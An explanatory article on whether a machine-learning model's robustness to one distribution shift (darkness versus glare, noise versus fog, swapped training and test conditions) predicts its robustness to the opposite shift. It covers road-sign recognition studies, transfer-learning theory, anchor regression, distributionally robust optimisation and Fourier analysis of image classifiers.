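# Whether robustness to one kind of distribution shift predicts robustness to the opposite kind

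## What is an opposite shift, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it meets in use. Robustness is how well the system keeps its performance, or its safe behaviour, under a stated shift. Researchers usually measure it by training a system on one collection of examples and scoring it on another that differs in a known way, such as darker photographs or data from a different hospital or a warmer decade. Many shifts come in pairs that appear to be opposites. Whether a system that copes with one shift in a pair will also cope with the other depends partly on how such systems work and partly on what "opposite" and "predict" mean. Researchers use both words in more than one way, and a result for one meaning may not apply to another.

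### Midday signs at dusk

Suppose a team photographs road signs at midday and labels each picture with the sign's meaning. It keeps some of the pictures as test data and uses the rest as training data for a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input. The classifier labels 95% of the test pictures correctly. It then runs in a car at dusk one day and in low sun on another. The signs still mean the same things, and only the light has changed.

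*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses almost this case, a vision model trained in daylight and used at night, as an example of covariate shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists two more categories. In a label shift, the mix of labels changes, as when the car leaves the city and passes fewer no-parking signs. In a concept shift, the rule itself changes, as it would if a country gave an old sign a new meaning.

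The failure can be drastic. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) trained sign detectors on Indian daytime images and tested them on real night scenes. One detector, YOLO-TS, scored 5.31% on a standard detection measure. It scored 91.82% when an equal number of night images was added to its training set and 92.06% when it was trained on night images alone, so the larger training set does not explain the improvement.

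How bad a shift is also depends on what the training set contains. The support of a distribution is the range of inputs it contains. If the midday collection includes a few signs under heavy cloud, dim pictures are rare but inside the support, and if it has none, they are outside it. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats rare and unseen values as separate problems. For unseen values, it also requires the training data to include at least two values of the property that changes. A classifier trained only on pictures taken in midday light has no chance to learn that light is irrelevant.

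Another problem involves correlation, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together, usually measured on a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) to +1 (perfect step). If most ellipses in a training set are blue and most hearts are red, a classifier meant to recognise shape can do well on that set by using colour, but it will fail once the colours are mixed. The link between colour and shape is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general.

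### Three senses of "opposite"

In the most familiar sense, opposite shifts move in opposite directions along the same axis, which is a property that can change, such as brightness. The midday classifier sits somewhere in the middle of the brightness axis, so it can be tested on both dusk and glare. Warmer and cooler climates form the same kind of pair. Image noise and fog are opposites in a looser sense, because noise adds fine detail to a picture and fog removes it.

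An opposite shift can also mean swapping the training and test conditions. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper on training for natural variation such as weather and lighting, uses "A→B" for training on condition A and testing on condition B, so the opposite of A→B is B→A. For road signs, one shift would be training on daytime images and testing on nighttime ones, and the opposite would be the reverse. Unlike the dusk-and-glare pair, this pair involves two classifiers, each with a single score, so the question of whether one model is robust in both directions does not arise. Robustness in one direction might still predict robustness in the other because of something about the training method or the two kinds of data.

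Clean pairs of this kind are hard to find. Mishra and Lone had classifiers trained only on night images, but they tested every classifier on night images, so they didn't measure the shift from night to day. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports road-sign results in both directions. Ordinary training reached 40.3% accuracy going from dim to bright images and 47.6% going from bright to dim. But the 40.3% comes from a German dataset and the 47.6% from a different one, so the gap could be due to the images as easily as the direction of the shift.

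In the last sense, two shifts are opposite when the classifier should keep its answer under one and change it under the other. Suppose mud splashes the edge of a speed-limit sign that reads 30. The classifier should still read it as 30. If somebody replaces the 3 with an 8, the classifier should change its answer, even though the replacement may alter no more pixels than the mud did. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this pair with deliberately constructed images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. One type of attack makes a small, meaningless change that flips the model's answer, while the other makes a small change that alters the true label but leaves the model's answer the same. They found that defences against the meaningless changes made models worse on the meaningful ones. In some cases the defence came with a mathematical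 proof that the model's answer could not change within a certain distance of the original image, but human labellers judged that the true class had changed well within that distance.

Here the rule for reading signs stays the same, and the label changes because the picture does. A label also changes in a concept shift, but there the rule changes, so the same picture gets a new label.

### Opposite to whom?

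Two shifts can look like opposites to a person without being opposites for the model. Darkening and brightening an image, for example, seem symmetrical. Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, trained seven fairly simple road-sign classifiers on clean images and tested them on artificially degraded ones at five levels of severity. Darkening lowered accuracy by a few percent at most, while severe overexposure lowered it by at least 27% for every classifier.

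They attribute the mild effect of darkening to a preprocessing step, normalization, which includes subtracting an image's average brightness and dividing by its spread. This helps with darkening but not with overexposure. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have values 100, 150 and 200. Halving the light makes them 50, 75 and 100, but after normalization both triples become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the classifier gets the same input. Tripling the light should make them 300, 450 and 600, but a standard image file can't store values above 255. All three become 255, and no later step can recover the edge between them. So although people think of "darker" and "brighter" as two ends of one scale, mild darkening is barely a shift for these classifiers, while overexposure destroys information.

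That result is from 2017 and used small models and synthetic darkness, so it does not show that dark images are easy in general. Real night images also have sensor noise, blur and headlight glare, and Mishra and Lone's daytime detectors performed far worse on them. But *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a system combining a camera with a laser scanner that missed 0.67% of signs by day, 0.36% at dusk or dawn and 0.17% at night. Road signs have reflective coatings that stand out in headlights, and cars drive more slowly at night, which gives the system more frames per sign. Human annotators also find it harder to check for distant signs in the dark, so the true night figure may be higher.

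The collapse and the 0.17% are compatible. Lazar and colleagues used data from a fleet that drove both by day and by night, so their system had very probably been trained on darkness. Their figures measure how hard each condition is for a system familiar with it, while Mishra and Lone's measure the effect of a new condition. In both studies, "night" also combines changes in light, speed, reflections and noise, which makes it a poor substitute for a change in brightness alone.

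### Two senses of "predicts"

Suppose a research group scores three models under two opposite shifts, A and B. It then makes each model more robust to A, say by adding examples of A to its training data, and scores it again. All the figures are invented.

| Model | A, before | B, before | A, after hardening | B, after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 58 | 70 | 53 |
| Second | 70 | 69 | 80 | 64 |
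| Third | 80 | 78 | 90 | 73 |

In the "before" columns, the models' scores under A and B have a correlation of 0.998, and a model's score under A can be used to estimate its score under B to within a couple of points. This is prediction across models, meaning that models that do better than others under one shift also do better under the opposite shift.

Along any row, the score under A rises by 10 and the score under B falls by 5. Robustness to A would predict robustness to B under intervention if changing a single model to improve its score under A also improved its score under B. Here the change lowers the score under B, so the intervention is a trade-off.

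Both facts hold because they come from different comparisons. The columns compare models that differ in general skill, perhaps because one had far more training data, and general skill helps everywhere. Each row compares the same model before and after hardening. Comparing only the hardened models would not reveal the trade-off either, because hardening moved all three by the same amount and the correlation among them is still 0.998. The correlation across all six versions is also positive, at about 0.66.

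A team could easily make the mistake of assuming that hardening a model against A will also raise its score under B. Suppose the team owns the first model, which scores 58 under B. The second model scores 70 under A and 69 under B, so the team hardens its own model until it also scores 70 under A, expecting a score near 69 under B. Its score under B falls to 53 instead.

The same confusion can make studies appear to disagree. One group could publish the columns and conclude that robustness to A and robustness to B go together, while another could publish the rows and conclude that they trade off against each other. Both would be right about the same three models. The reverse can also happen. If three models score 80/60, 70/70 and 60/80 on A and B, their scores are perfectly negatively correlated, yet more training data might still raise both scores for each model.

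Psychologists have long known this pattern. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) collects examples in which a link across people reverses within each person. People who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Real cases are often less uniform than the table, where every model loses the same 5 points when hardened. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) describes data on fear and avoidance in which the correlations across people were all positive, but the relationship over time varied between individuals. In some the two were unrelated, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. Similarly, a trade-off that appears in one model may be absent from another.

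The best-known support for prediction across models is *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together over a wide range of models, though less tightly for some corruptions (standard degradations of an image, such as noise or blur, that leave its label unchanged). Each comparison pairs a familiar test with a shifted one, so the finding does not directly cover opposite shifts. For intervention, *GC-ART* (2026) offers a small case that includes both directions. Three learned brightness correctors, each placed in front of an image classifier, improved its accuracy on darkened pictures by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points on average. On brightened pictures they neither helped nor hurt much, since the three corrected systems and the plain classifier all scored within 0.71 points of one another.

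Prediction across models may have little to do with robustness. Suppose the three invented models score 70, 80 and 90 on familiar data, and each loses exactly 10 points under A and 11 or 12 under B. None is noticeably more robust than the others, if robustness means how much of its score a model keeps. The correlation between their scores under A and B is still near-perfect, because the models that do better on familiar data also do better under both shifts. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) address this by using each model's score on familiar data to estimate its score on each shifted test, then correlating only the differences between the actual and estimated scores. For the invented models, this method would find nothing to correlate under A, because all three score exactly as expected.

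### One direction tested, two directions met

People who test driving software have tended to choose either dusk or glare rather than test both. *Learning Multi-Scale Photo Exposure Correction* (2020) noted that photographs can be too bright or too dark, and that most earlier work had dealt mainly with the dark ones. Road-sign collections consist mostly of daytime images. When researchers have added missing conditions, they have often added one at a time. Mishra and Lone supply night scenes from India. *GLARE* (2022) supplies 2,157 images from the Orlando area with the sun in view, reports that glare noticeably hurts current detectors, and leaves night driving to future work. Together, the two sets of results show that either condition can cause trouble, but neither shows whether the detectors that do best at night also do best against the sun.

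Boglioni and colleagues observe that most studies of how language models generalise use only one shifted test set per task, and they see no prior reason to expect success on one such set to carry over to another. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the ranking of methods changed depending on which part of the environment shifted. They argue that a claim of robustness should name the change that was tested.

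Which sense of "predicts" matters depends on the decision. A carmaker choosing among finished classifiers with only their dusk scores needs prediction across models. If it holds, the classifier that does best at dusk is a reasonable choice for glare. An engineer who is about to retrain the chosen classifier on dusk images needs prediction under intervention. She can't establish that from a ranking of other people's classifiers, so she would have to retrain a copy and test it in glare.

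## What does theory say about when robustness carries over?

For a linear classifier, the question has an exact answer. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant b, and labels the input positive if this score, w·x + b, is above zero. The score of a correctly labelled positive item is its margin, m. If a shift adds d to every input, the item's score becomes m + w·d, so it keeps its label exactly when w·d > −m. A negative item with score −m keeps its label exactly when w·d < m. A shift that raises scores therefore moves positive items further from the threshold and correctly labelled negative items towards it, and the opposite shift does the reverse.

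Suppose a linear classifier with weights 2 and −1 gives four positive items scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and four negative items scores of −0.5, −1, −2 and −3. A shift d that adds 1 to the first feature and 0.5 to the second raises every score by w·d = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. All the positive items stay correctly classified, but the negative items at −0.5 and −1 move to 1 and 0.5 and get the wrong label. The opposite shift, −d, lowers every score by 1.5, so the only errors are the positive items at 0.5 and 1. The classifier makes two errors out of eight under either shift.

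This happens whenever the two classes are equally common and have the same spread of margins, because each error that d causes in one class has a counterpart that −d causes in the other. Total error under d then perfectly predicts total error under −d, but the same isn't true of error within a class. Someone who only cares about missed positives, such as undetected stop signs, would see no failures under d and a 50% failure rate under −d.

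What happens when an engineer hardens the classifier against d depends on how she does it. She could lower the constant b by 0.75, which moves the boundary away from the negative items. Or she could change the weights so that the classifier is half as sensitive to the shift, with w·d = 0.75. If the margins stay the same in the second case, the errors are:

| Classifier | No shift | Under d | Under −d |
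|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Boundary moved | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sensitivity halved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Moving the boundary improves robustness to shifts in one direction but reduces it in the other, while lowering sensitivity to the shifted axis helps in both directions. Lowering sensitivity often has a drawback, though, because ignoring an axis that carries information about the label shrinks the margins.

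Class imbalance, a curved decision rule and one-sided training data can each break the symmetry. If there are 90 positive items and 10 negative ones, and half of each class lies within 1.5 of the boundary, d causes errors on 5 negative items and −d causes errors on 45 positive ones. With a curved rule, opposite shifts can change the score by different amounts. If the score is x² − 4, moving an item from 3 to 4 raises its score by 7, but moving it from 3 to 2 lowers it by only 5. The calculation also assumes that the true boundary is the same straight line wherever the shift takes the data. If the training data cover only one end of the axis, we can't use them to check this assumption at the other end.

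### Wide data and narrow data

Support inclusion means that one dataset's range contains all of another's. A learner trained on the wider range has seen the kinds of input in the narrower one, while a learner trained on the narrower range may have to extrapolate. These two cases are opposite shifts in the sense that the training and test conditions are swapped.

Suppose each input is a single number, and the correct label is positive above 1.5 and negative otherwise. The wide dataset is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the narrow one from 0 to 1. With enough wide data, a learner finds a threshold near 1.5 and labels the whole narrow dataset correctly. Every item in the narrow dataset is negative, so any threshold of 1 or more fits it. A learner that picks 1 or 2 mislabels 25% of the wide dataset, and adding more data from the narrow range will not help.

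*On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-dimensional version. The wide dataset fills a square, and the narrow one lies on a horizontal line across its middle. The true boundary is vertical and cuts both in half. Training on the square determines the boundary, but training on the line shows only where the boundary crosses it, so the boundary could pass through that point at almost any angle. Two such boundaries can agree everywhere on the line and disagree on nearly all of the square.

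But narrow data can also be enough. Zhang and colleagues consider a wide dataset from 0 to 1 with the true threshold at 0.5, and a narrow one around the threshold, say from 0.45 to 0.55. A classifier with its threshold at 0.51 gets 1% of the wide data wrong and 10% of the narrow data wrong. So a classifier can do well on the wide data and much worse on the narrow data, but one that does well on the narrow data does even better on the wide data.

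Whether robustness carries over seems to depend on whether the training data include the inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. Narrow data suffice in the last example only because the learner already knows that there is a single threshold. If the true labels changed again at 0.8, the narrow data would not show it. The same question arises with today's weather records, which may or may not contain the conditions of a warmer or cooler climate.

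### When data are thin rather than missing

Often both datasets cover the same range but one has very few examples in an important part of it. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure the effect of this with what they call a transfer exponent. A learner trains on a source distribution P and faces a target distribution Q, and the best rule, h\*, is the same for both. The marginal transfer exponent from P to Q is the smallest γ for which some constant C satisfies

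C · P(h ≠ h\*) ≥ Q(h ≠ h\*)^γ

for every candidate rule h. Here P(h ≠ h\*) is the share of source inputs on which h and h\* disagree, and Q(h ≠ h\*) is the share of target inputs. (A second version uses error rates instead of disagreements, and the two are equal when labels contain no noise.) If γ is 1, the target error is at most a fixed multiple of the source error. If γ is 3 and C is 1, a source error of 0.001 allows a target error of 0.1.

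In one of their examples, the exponent is γ (say, 3) in one direction and 1 in the other.

1. Inputs run from −1 to 1, and the correct threshold is 0. Q is spread evenly over the whole range.
2. P is the same as Q below 0. Above 0 its density is proportional to t², so it has the same total amount of data there but very little of it close to the threshold.
3. A classifier puts its threshold at t, slightly above 0, and so mislabels everything between 0 and t. That is t/2 of the target data but only t³/2 of the source data. At t = 0.1, it is 5% of the target and 0.05% of the source.
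4. The source error shrinks as the cube of the target error, so the exponent from P to Q is 3.
5. Now exchange the two, so that Q is the source. For thresholds above 0, the errors on P are smaller than those on Q. For thresholds below 0, where both distributions are even, they are equal. The error on P is never more than the error on Q, and the exponent is 1.

Without label noise, target error falls roughly as n^(−1/γ), where n is the number of source examples. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, 10,000 examples give an error of about 0.05 when transferring from P to Q and 0.0001 from Q to P. Transfer from P to Q would need about a trillion examples to reach an error of 0.0001.

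The reason is that a sample from P leaves a gap around the threshold. With 10,000 examples, the closest one above 0 is typically about 0.06 away. Every threshold in that gap fits the source data equally well, but one at the far end mislabels about 3% of the target. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the sample doesn't determine where in the gap the true threshold lies.

The exponent in one direction does not determine the exponent in the other. If Q were also thin near the threshold, but on the lower side, the exponent would be 3 in both directions. Training on the target distribution is not always best, either. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe "super-transfer", with an exponent below 1, in which the source has extra data near the boundary and a model learns the rule faster from it than from target data. Similarly, a model might learn a rule for a noisy application faster from clean laboratory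 data than from the application's own data.

These results assume that one rule is best for both distributions and that the learner chooses from a class of rules of limited complexity. They describe how quickly error falls as the learner gets more data, so a carmaker with two finished classifiers could not use the exponent to tell which is more robust.

### Why a distance between datasets is not enough

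A mathematical distance between two datasets P and Q is symmetric, so it can't capture whether getting from P to Q is harder than getting from Q to P. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and it is the same in both directions.

Some distances are also too pessimistic in the easy direction. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, the source is spread from 0 to 2, the target is spread from 0 to 1, and the threshold is at 0.5. Half the source examples fall in the target range, so learning is about as fast as with half as many target examples. Yet a standard measure, the largest gap between any classifier's source and target error, is 0.25. A bound on target error that adds this gap to the source error can therefore never be below 25%.

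Asymmetric measures existed before the transfer exponent, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same inputs. It doesn't take the classification task into account, and it can be infinite even when the difference between the supports doesn't affect the task. Suppose the source inputs lie on a sphere around the origin and the target inputs are the same points doubled, with their labels unchanged. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives x and 2x the same label, so it is equally accurate on both distributions whichever one it was trained on, but the divergence is infinite.

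Zhang and colleagues' localized discrepancy is asymmetric because it includes only classifiers whose source error is below some level r. For the square and the line, it is 0 from the square to the line if r is below a quarter, and 1 from the line to the square. The older, symmetric version is 1 in both directions. However, r has to be larger than the lowest combined error that any one classifier achieves on the two datasets, which nobody can compute without target labels.

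Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study learners that have labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In one example, inputs lie on a circle and the true boundary is a line through the centre, tilted by up to 45 degrees from vertical. One dataset covers the top and bottom quarters of the circle, where all the possible boundaries cross it, and the other covers the left and right quarters. With unlimited data from the top and bottom, a learner can find the boundary and make no errors on the sides. Unlimited data from the sides is consistent with every possible boundary, so even the best learner averages 25% error on the top and bottom. The transfer exponent reflects this difference, but the Wasserstein distance doesn't, because it is the same in both directions.

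In another of their examples, the exponent fails to distinguish a better source from a worse one. The target runs from −1 to 1, and the threshold could be anywhere in that range. One source has no data between −1 and 1, and the other has none between −0.5 and 0.5. The best possible learner averages 25% error with the first and about 6% with the second, but the exponent is infinite for both because it reflects the worst rule that still fits. Dong and colleagues propose instead measuring how uncertain the target labels remain, on average, over all the rules that fit. For the hardest cases, this measure is 0.72 with the first source and 0.36 with the second. It requires an extra assumption about how probable each rule is before any data arrive.

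Other refinements deal with unbounded data. One family of exponents compares how much source and target data lie within a small radius of a point. The original version uses the worst point, while a later one averages over test points (*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, 2026). Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, notes that exponents of this type become infinite on unbounded data. The paper proposes using the transfer function instead, which measures how much target data lies where source data is sparse.

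The difference between directions can still be large. Suppose both distributions are Pareto, a standard model for quantities with occasional extreme values, with tail indices of 1 (extremes are common) and 3 (extremes are rare). For a smooth function of one variable, Zamolodtchikov's result implies that squared error falls with the number of examples n roughly as n^(−2/3) if extremes are common in the source, and as n^(−1/4) if they are rare. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the squared errors are about 0.002 and 0.1.

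### Guarantees that cover both directions

Some methods protect against a shift and its reverse by design. The clearest case is anchor regression, a method for predicting a number from other numbers (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018, *Anchor regression*). An anchor is a variable that influences the data but that nothing else in the system influences, such as the laboratory or batch a measurement came from. The method splits prediction errors into a part that the anchors explain and a remainder, and gives the first part extra weight.

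Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this weighted error equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. A shift v is in the set if vvᵀ is no larger than the weight times a matrix measuring how much the anchors moved the data in training. Because vvᵀ is the same for v and −v, the set contains the reverse of every shift in it.

In their worked example, a hidden variable H affects both the predictor X and the outcome Y. During training the anchor A is +1 or −1 at random, X is A + H plus noise, and Y is X + 2H plus noise. All the noise has variance 1. In use, a fixed shift t replaces A. If the model predicts Y as bX, its expected squared error is

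(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

Ordinary least squares gives b ≈ 1.67, anchor regression with a weight of 5 gives b ≈ 1.29, and the true causal effect is b = 1.

| Method | t = 0 | t = ±1.8 | t = ±3 | t = ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, weight 5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Causal effect | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each figure is the same for positive and negative t, so in this setting a model's error under a shift in one direction exactly predicts its error under an equal shift in the other. Reducing the coefficient towards 1 lowers error equally for large shifts in either direction, but raises it on unshifted data.

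Least squares is just as symmetric as anchor regression here, so the symmetry comes from the linear model, not the robust method. The symmetry also depends on the predictions having no constant error. If every least-squares prediction were 1 too low, the error would drop from 7.2 to 4.2 at t = 3 and rise to 12.2 at t = −3. An engineer who tuned the constant on data from t = 3 would see an improvement there but make the error in the other direction much worse, just as moving the boundary did for the linear classifier.

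The guarantee assumes a linear system and unchanging noise. It also covers only the kinds of variation that the anchors produced in training, up to a limited size. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), the weight corresponds to a multiple of the variation already present in the data. Setting it to 5 prepares the model for shifts about √5, or 2.2, times as large as the typical shift in training.

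Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, show that when data shift along an axis that never varied in training, the lowest worst-case error any method can guarantee keeps growing with the size of the shift, whereas it levels off for axes that did vary. In tests on gene-expression data, existing robust methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from unfamiliar environments. A reversed shift along a familiar axis is much easier to handle. In the same linear set-up, data from one unshifted environment and one shifted by +μ are enough to justify a guarantee for −μ, because linearity makes data from −μ unnecessary.

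Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which doesn't require a linear model, chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over every distribution within some distance r of the training data. If the distance is Wasserstein, these distributions include the training data shifted up by r and the training data shifted down by r. In a newer method, robust satisficing, the user picks an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The method then looks for the decision whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the data move away from the training distribution.

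DRO can cover shifts in both directions without improving robustness to both. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy problem in which the loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x must be between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, which gives zero loss. If z then moves to 1.5 or 0.5, the loss rises to 0.5. DRO with any radius below 1 also chooses x = 1, so its loss is the same as ordinary training's under both shifts.

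Robust satisficing with an acceptable loss of 0.2 picks x = 0.8. The loss at z = 1.5 falls to 0.2, while the loss at z = 0.5 rises to 0.6. Despite this trade-off between opposite directions, the method's guarantee holds in both. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.2 plus 0.8 times the size of the shift, which is 0.6 for a shift of 0.5. For image classifiers, some stronger results show that no model can resist certain combinations of perturbations at once, as the next section describes.

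### Knowing the size of a shift but not its direction

Li and colleagues' bounds favour DRO over robust satisficing when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. She can set the radius to the known size, which guarantees that the true distribution is within sampling error of the set that DRO protects. Robust satisficing incurs a similar penalty for caution but remains sensitive to the shift.

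They test this on a stocking problem in which a shop orders two products before it knows the demand. Running out costs 3 per unit for the first product and 5 for the second, while a leftover unit of either costs 1. Demand then shifts by a known amount in one of 500 random directions. DRO had lower losses than robust satisficing overall, and robust satisficing did worse than ordinary training. But DRO's advantage over ordinary training depended on the direction of the shift. Although the analyst hadn't specified a direction, DRO ordered more of the second product because running out of it costs more. This helped when demand for the second product rose and could hurt when demand for the first rose instead.

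If someone knows the direction of a shift but not its size, robust satisficing can do better than DRO if they greatly underestimate the size. The true distribution then lies well outside DRO's radius, while robust satisficing still limits how fast losses grow as the shift grows. The theory doesn't show which method is better when the guess is right or too high. In the stocking problem, robust satisficing could do better than DRO when demand rose mainly for the second product and the guess was much too low, but DRO did better when the guess was too high.

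The comparison is between upper bounds on loss for particular ways of using the information to choose settings, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that other settings may work better. The bounds assume that the data and losses are bounded and that a small change in the data can't cause a sudden jump in the loss. The comparison also assumes that the best decision on the training distribution is well defined, so that moving away from it raises the loss by a definite amount.

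Knowing the direction of a shift can also make a guarantee much tighter. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) calculate a range that should contain a causal effect in a population nobody has studied, such as the effect of a therapy in a rural region after a trial in a city. An analyst can specify the direction and size of the shift she expects in a mechanism. Where both ranges were informative, the one that used this information was several times narrower than the general one. The narrower range holds only if the actual shift matches what she specified, so an analyst who might be wrong about the direction needs the wider range.

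## Does making an image classifier robust to one perturbation weaken it against the opposite one?

Training an image classifier on noisy pictures greatly improves its accuracy on them, but in the best-known experiments it also made classifiers considerably worse in fog. Noise and fog are opposites only in their effect on fine detail, and training on noise tends to help with blur, which is the opposite of noise in the same way. It is more useful to ask which features of an image the classifier relies on, and whether the new conditions leave them intact, than to ask whether two perturbations are opposites.

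### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes from place to place in an image. A sky that fades towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a shirt has a high one. Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies, and a calculation known as the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. Take a row of four pixels:

| Component | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
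|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slow wave | −50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast wave | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Brightness | 60 | 40 | 160 | 140 |

The slow wave makes the left half dark and the right half bright, while the fast wave adds texture. Halving the contrast gives pixel values of 80, 70, 130 and 120. This halves both waves, changing the slow one by 25 at each pixel and the fast one by 5. Lowering the contrast is therefore mostly a low-frequency change, because the picture was mostly low-frequency.

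Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels combines a slow (low-frequency) wave and a fast (high-frequency) one. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels the fast wave but only weakens the slow one. Photographs are generally like this row. Random noise adds equal amounts at every frequency, so it has much more high-frequency content than a photograph. Fog changes mainly a photograph's low frequencies.

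### What training on noise costs

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared three versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The first was trained normally, and the second was trained on photographs with random noise added to every pixel. The third had adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for a small change to each training image that will cause an error, and the network learns from the altered image. They repeated the noise experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

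To find out which frequencies each network was sensitive to, they drew what they call a Fourier heat map:

1. Make a pattern that contains a single wave, with one frequency and one orientation.
2. Scale it to a fixed strength, and add it to or subtract it from each test image.
3. Record how often the network gets the resulting images wrong.
4. Repeat for every other wave, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

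The ordinary network was sensitive to added noise at all but the lowest frequencies. The two hardened networks were far more robust to high-frequency noise but somewhat less robust to noise at the lowest frequencies. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either hardened network.

Standard corruptions gave a similar pattern. These are accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity:

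| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

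Training on noisy images raised accuracy by 25 percentage points under shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 in low contrast. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 44.9% to 69.6% under random noise, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% in fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% in low contrast.

The case against adversarial training is less clear. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin and colleagues' own tests, the adversarially trained network was only about 5 points less accurate than the ordinary one in low contrast, averaged over all severities, and 9 points less accurate on uncorrupted images. If robustness is measured by the drop from accuracy on uncorrupted images, the adversarially trained network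 was slightly more robust to low contrast, dropping 10 points rather than 14. In fog it was less accurate than the ordinary network and also had the larger drop, 15 points rather than 6.

Whether hardening helps overall depends on how we average the scores. Across all 15 corruptions, mean accuracy rose from 77.3% to 82.9% with noise training and to 81.0% with adversarial training. Another common measure divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, so the ordinary network scores 100 and lower is better. On this measure the noise-trained network scored 98 and the adversarially trained one 108, which is worse than no hardening. The ordinary network made few errors in fog, so a rise in error from 10% to 28% counts as nearly tripling it.

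Yin and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, using a filter that removed the very lowest frequencies from every image. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and in low contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered accuracy under random noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. The trade-off on ImageNet therefore ran in both directions. On CIFAR-10, however, the same kind of filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, though more on the high-frequency ones.

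### Why training on noise can help with blur

Training on noise raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on three of the five blurs, including by 24 points on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. It lowered accuracy by 1 point on defocus blur and 4 points on motion blur. If opposite effects on fine detail were what mattered, training on noise should have hurt accuracy most on blur. The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the ordinary one on three blurs and within about a point of it on the other two, even though it was 9 points less accurate on uncorrupted images.

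Noise obscures fine detail and blur removes it, but both leave large shapes and areas of colour recognisable. A network that has learned to do without fine detail can cope with either. Training on blurred images can also help with noise. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with a filter that blurred every image by removing high frequencies, its accuracy under shot noise rose from 67.7% to 74.5%.

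For the linear classifier in the previous section, lowering sensitivity to an axis reduced errors in both directions along it. Similarly, making a network less sensitive to fine detail seems to reduce errors both when fine detail is added and when it is removed. Fog and low contrast mainly affect coarse features, which a network has to depend on more when it makes less use of fine detail.

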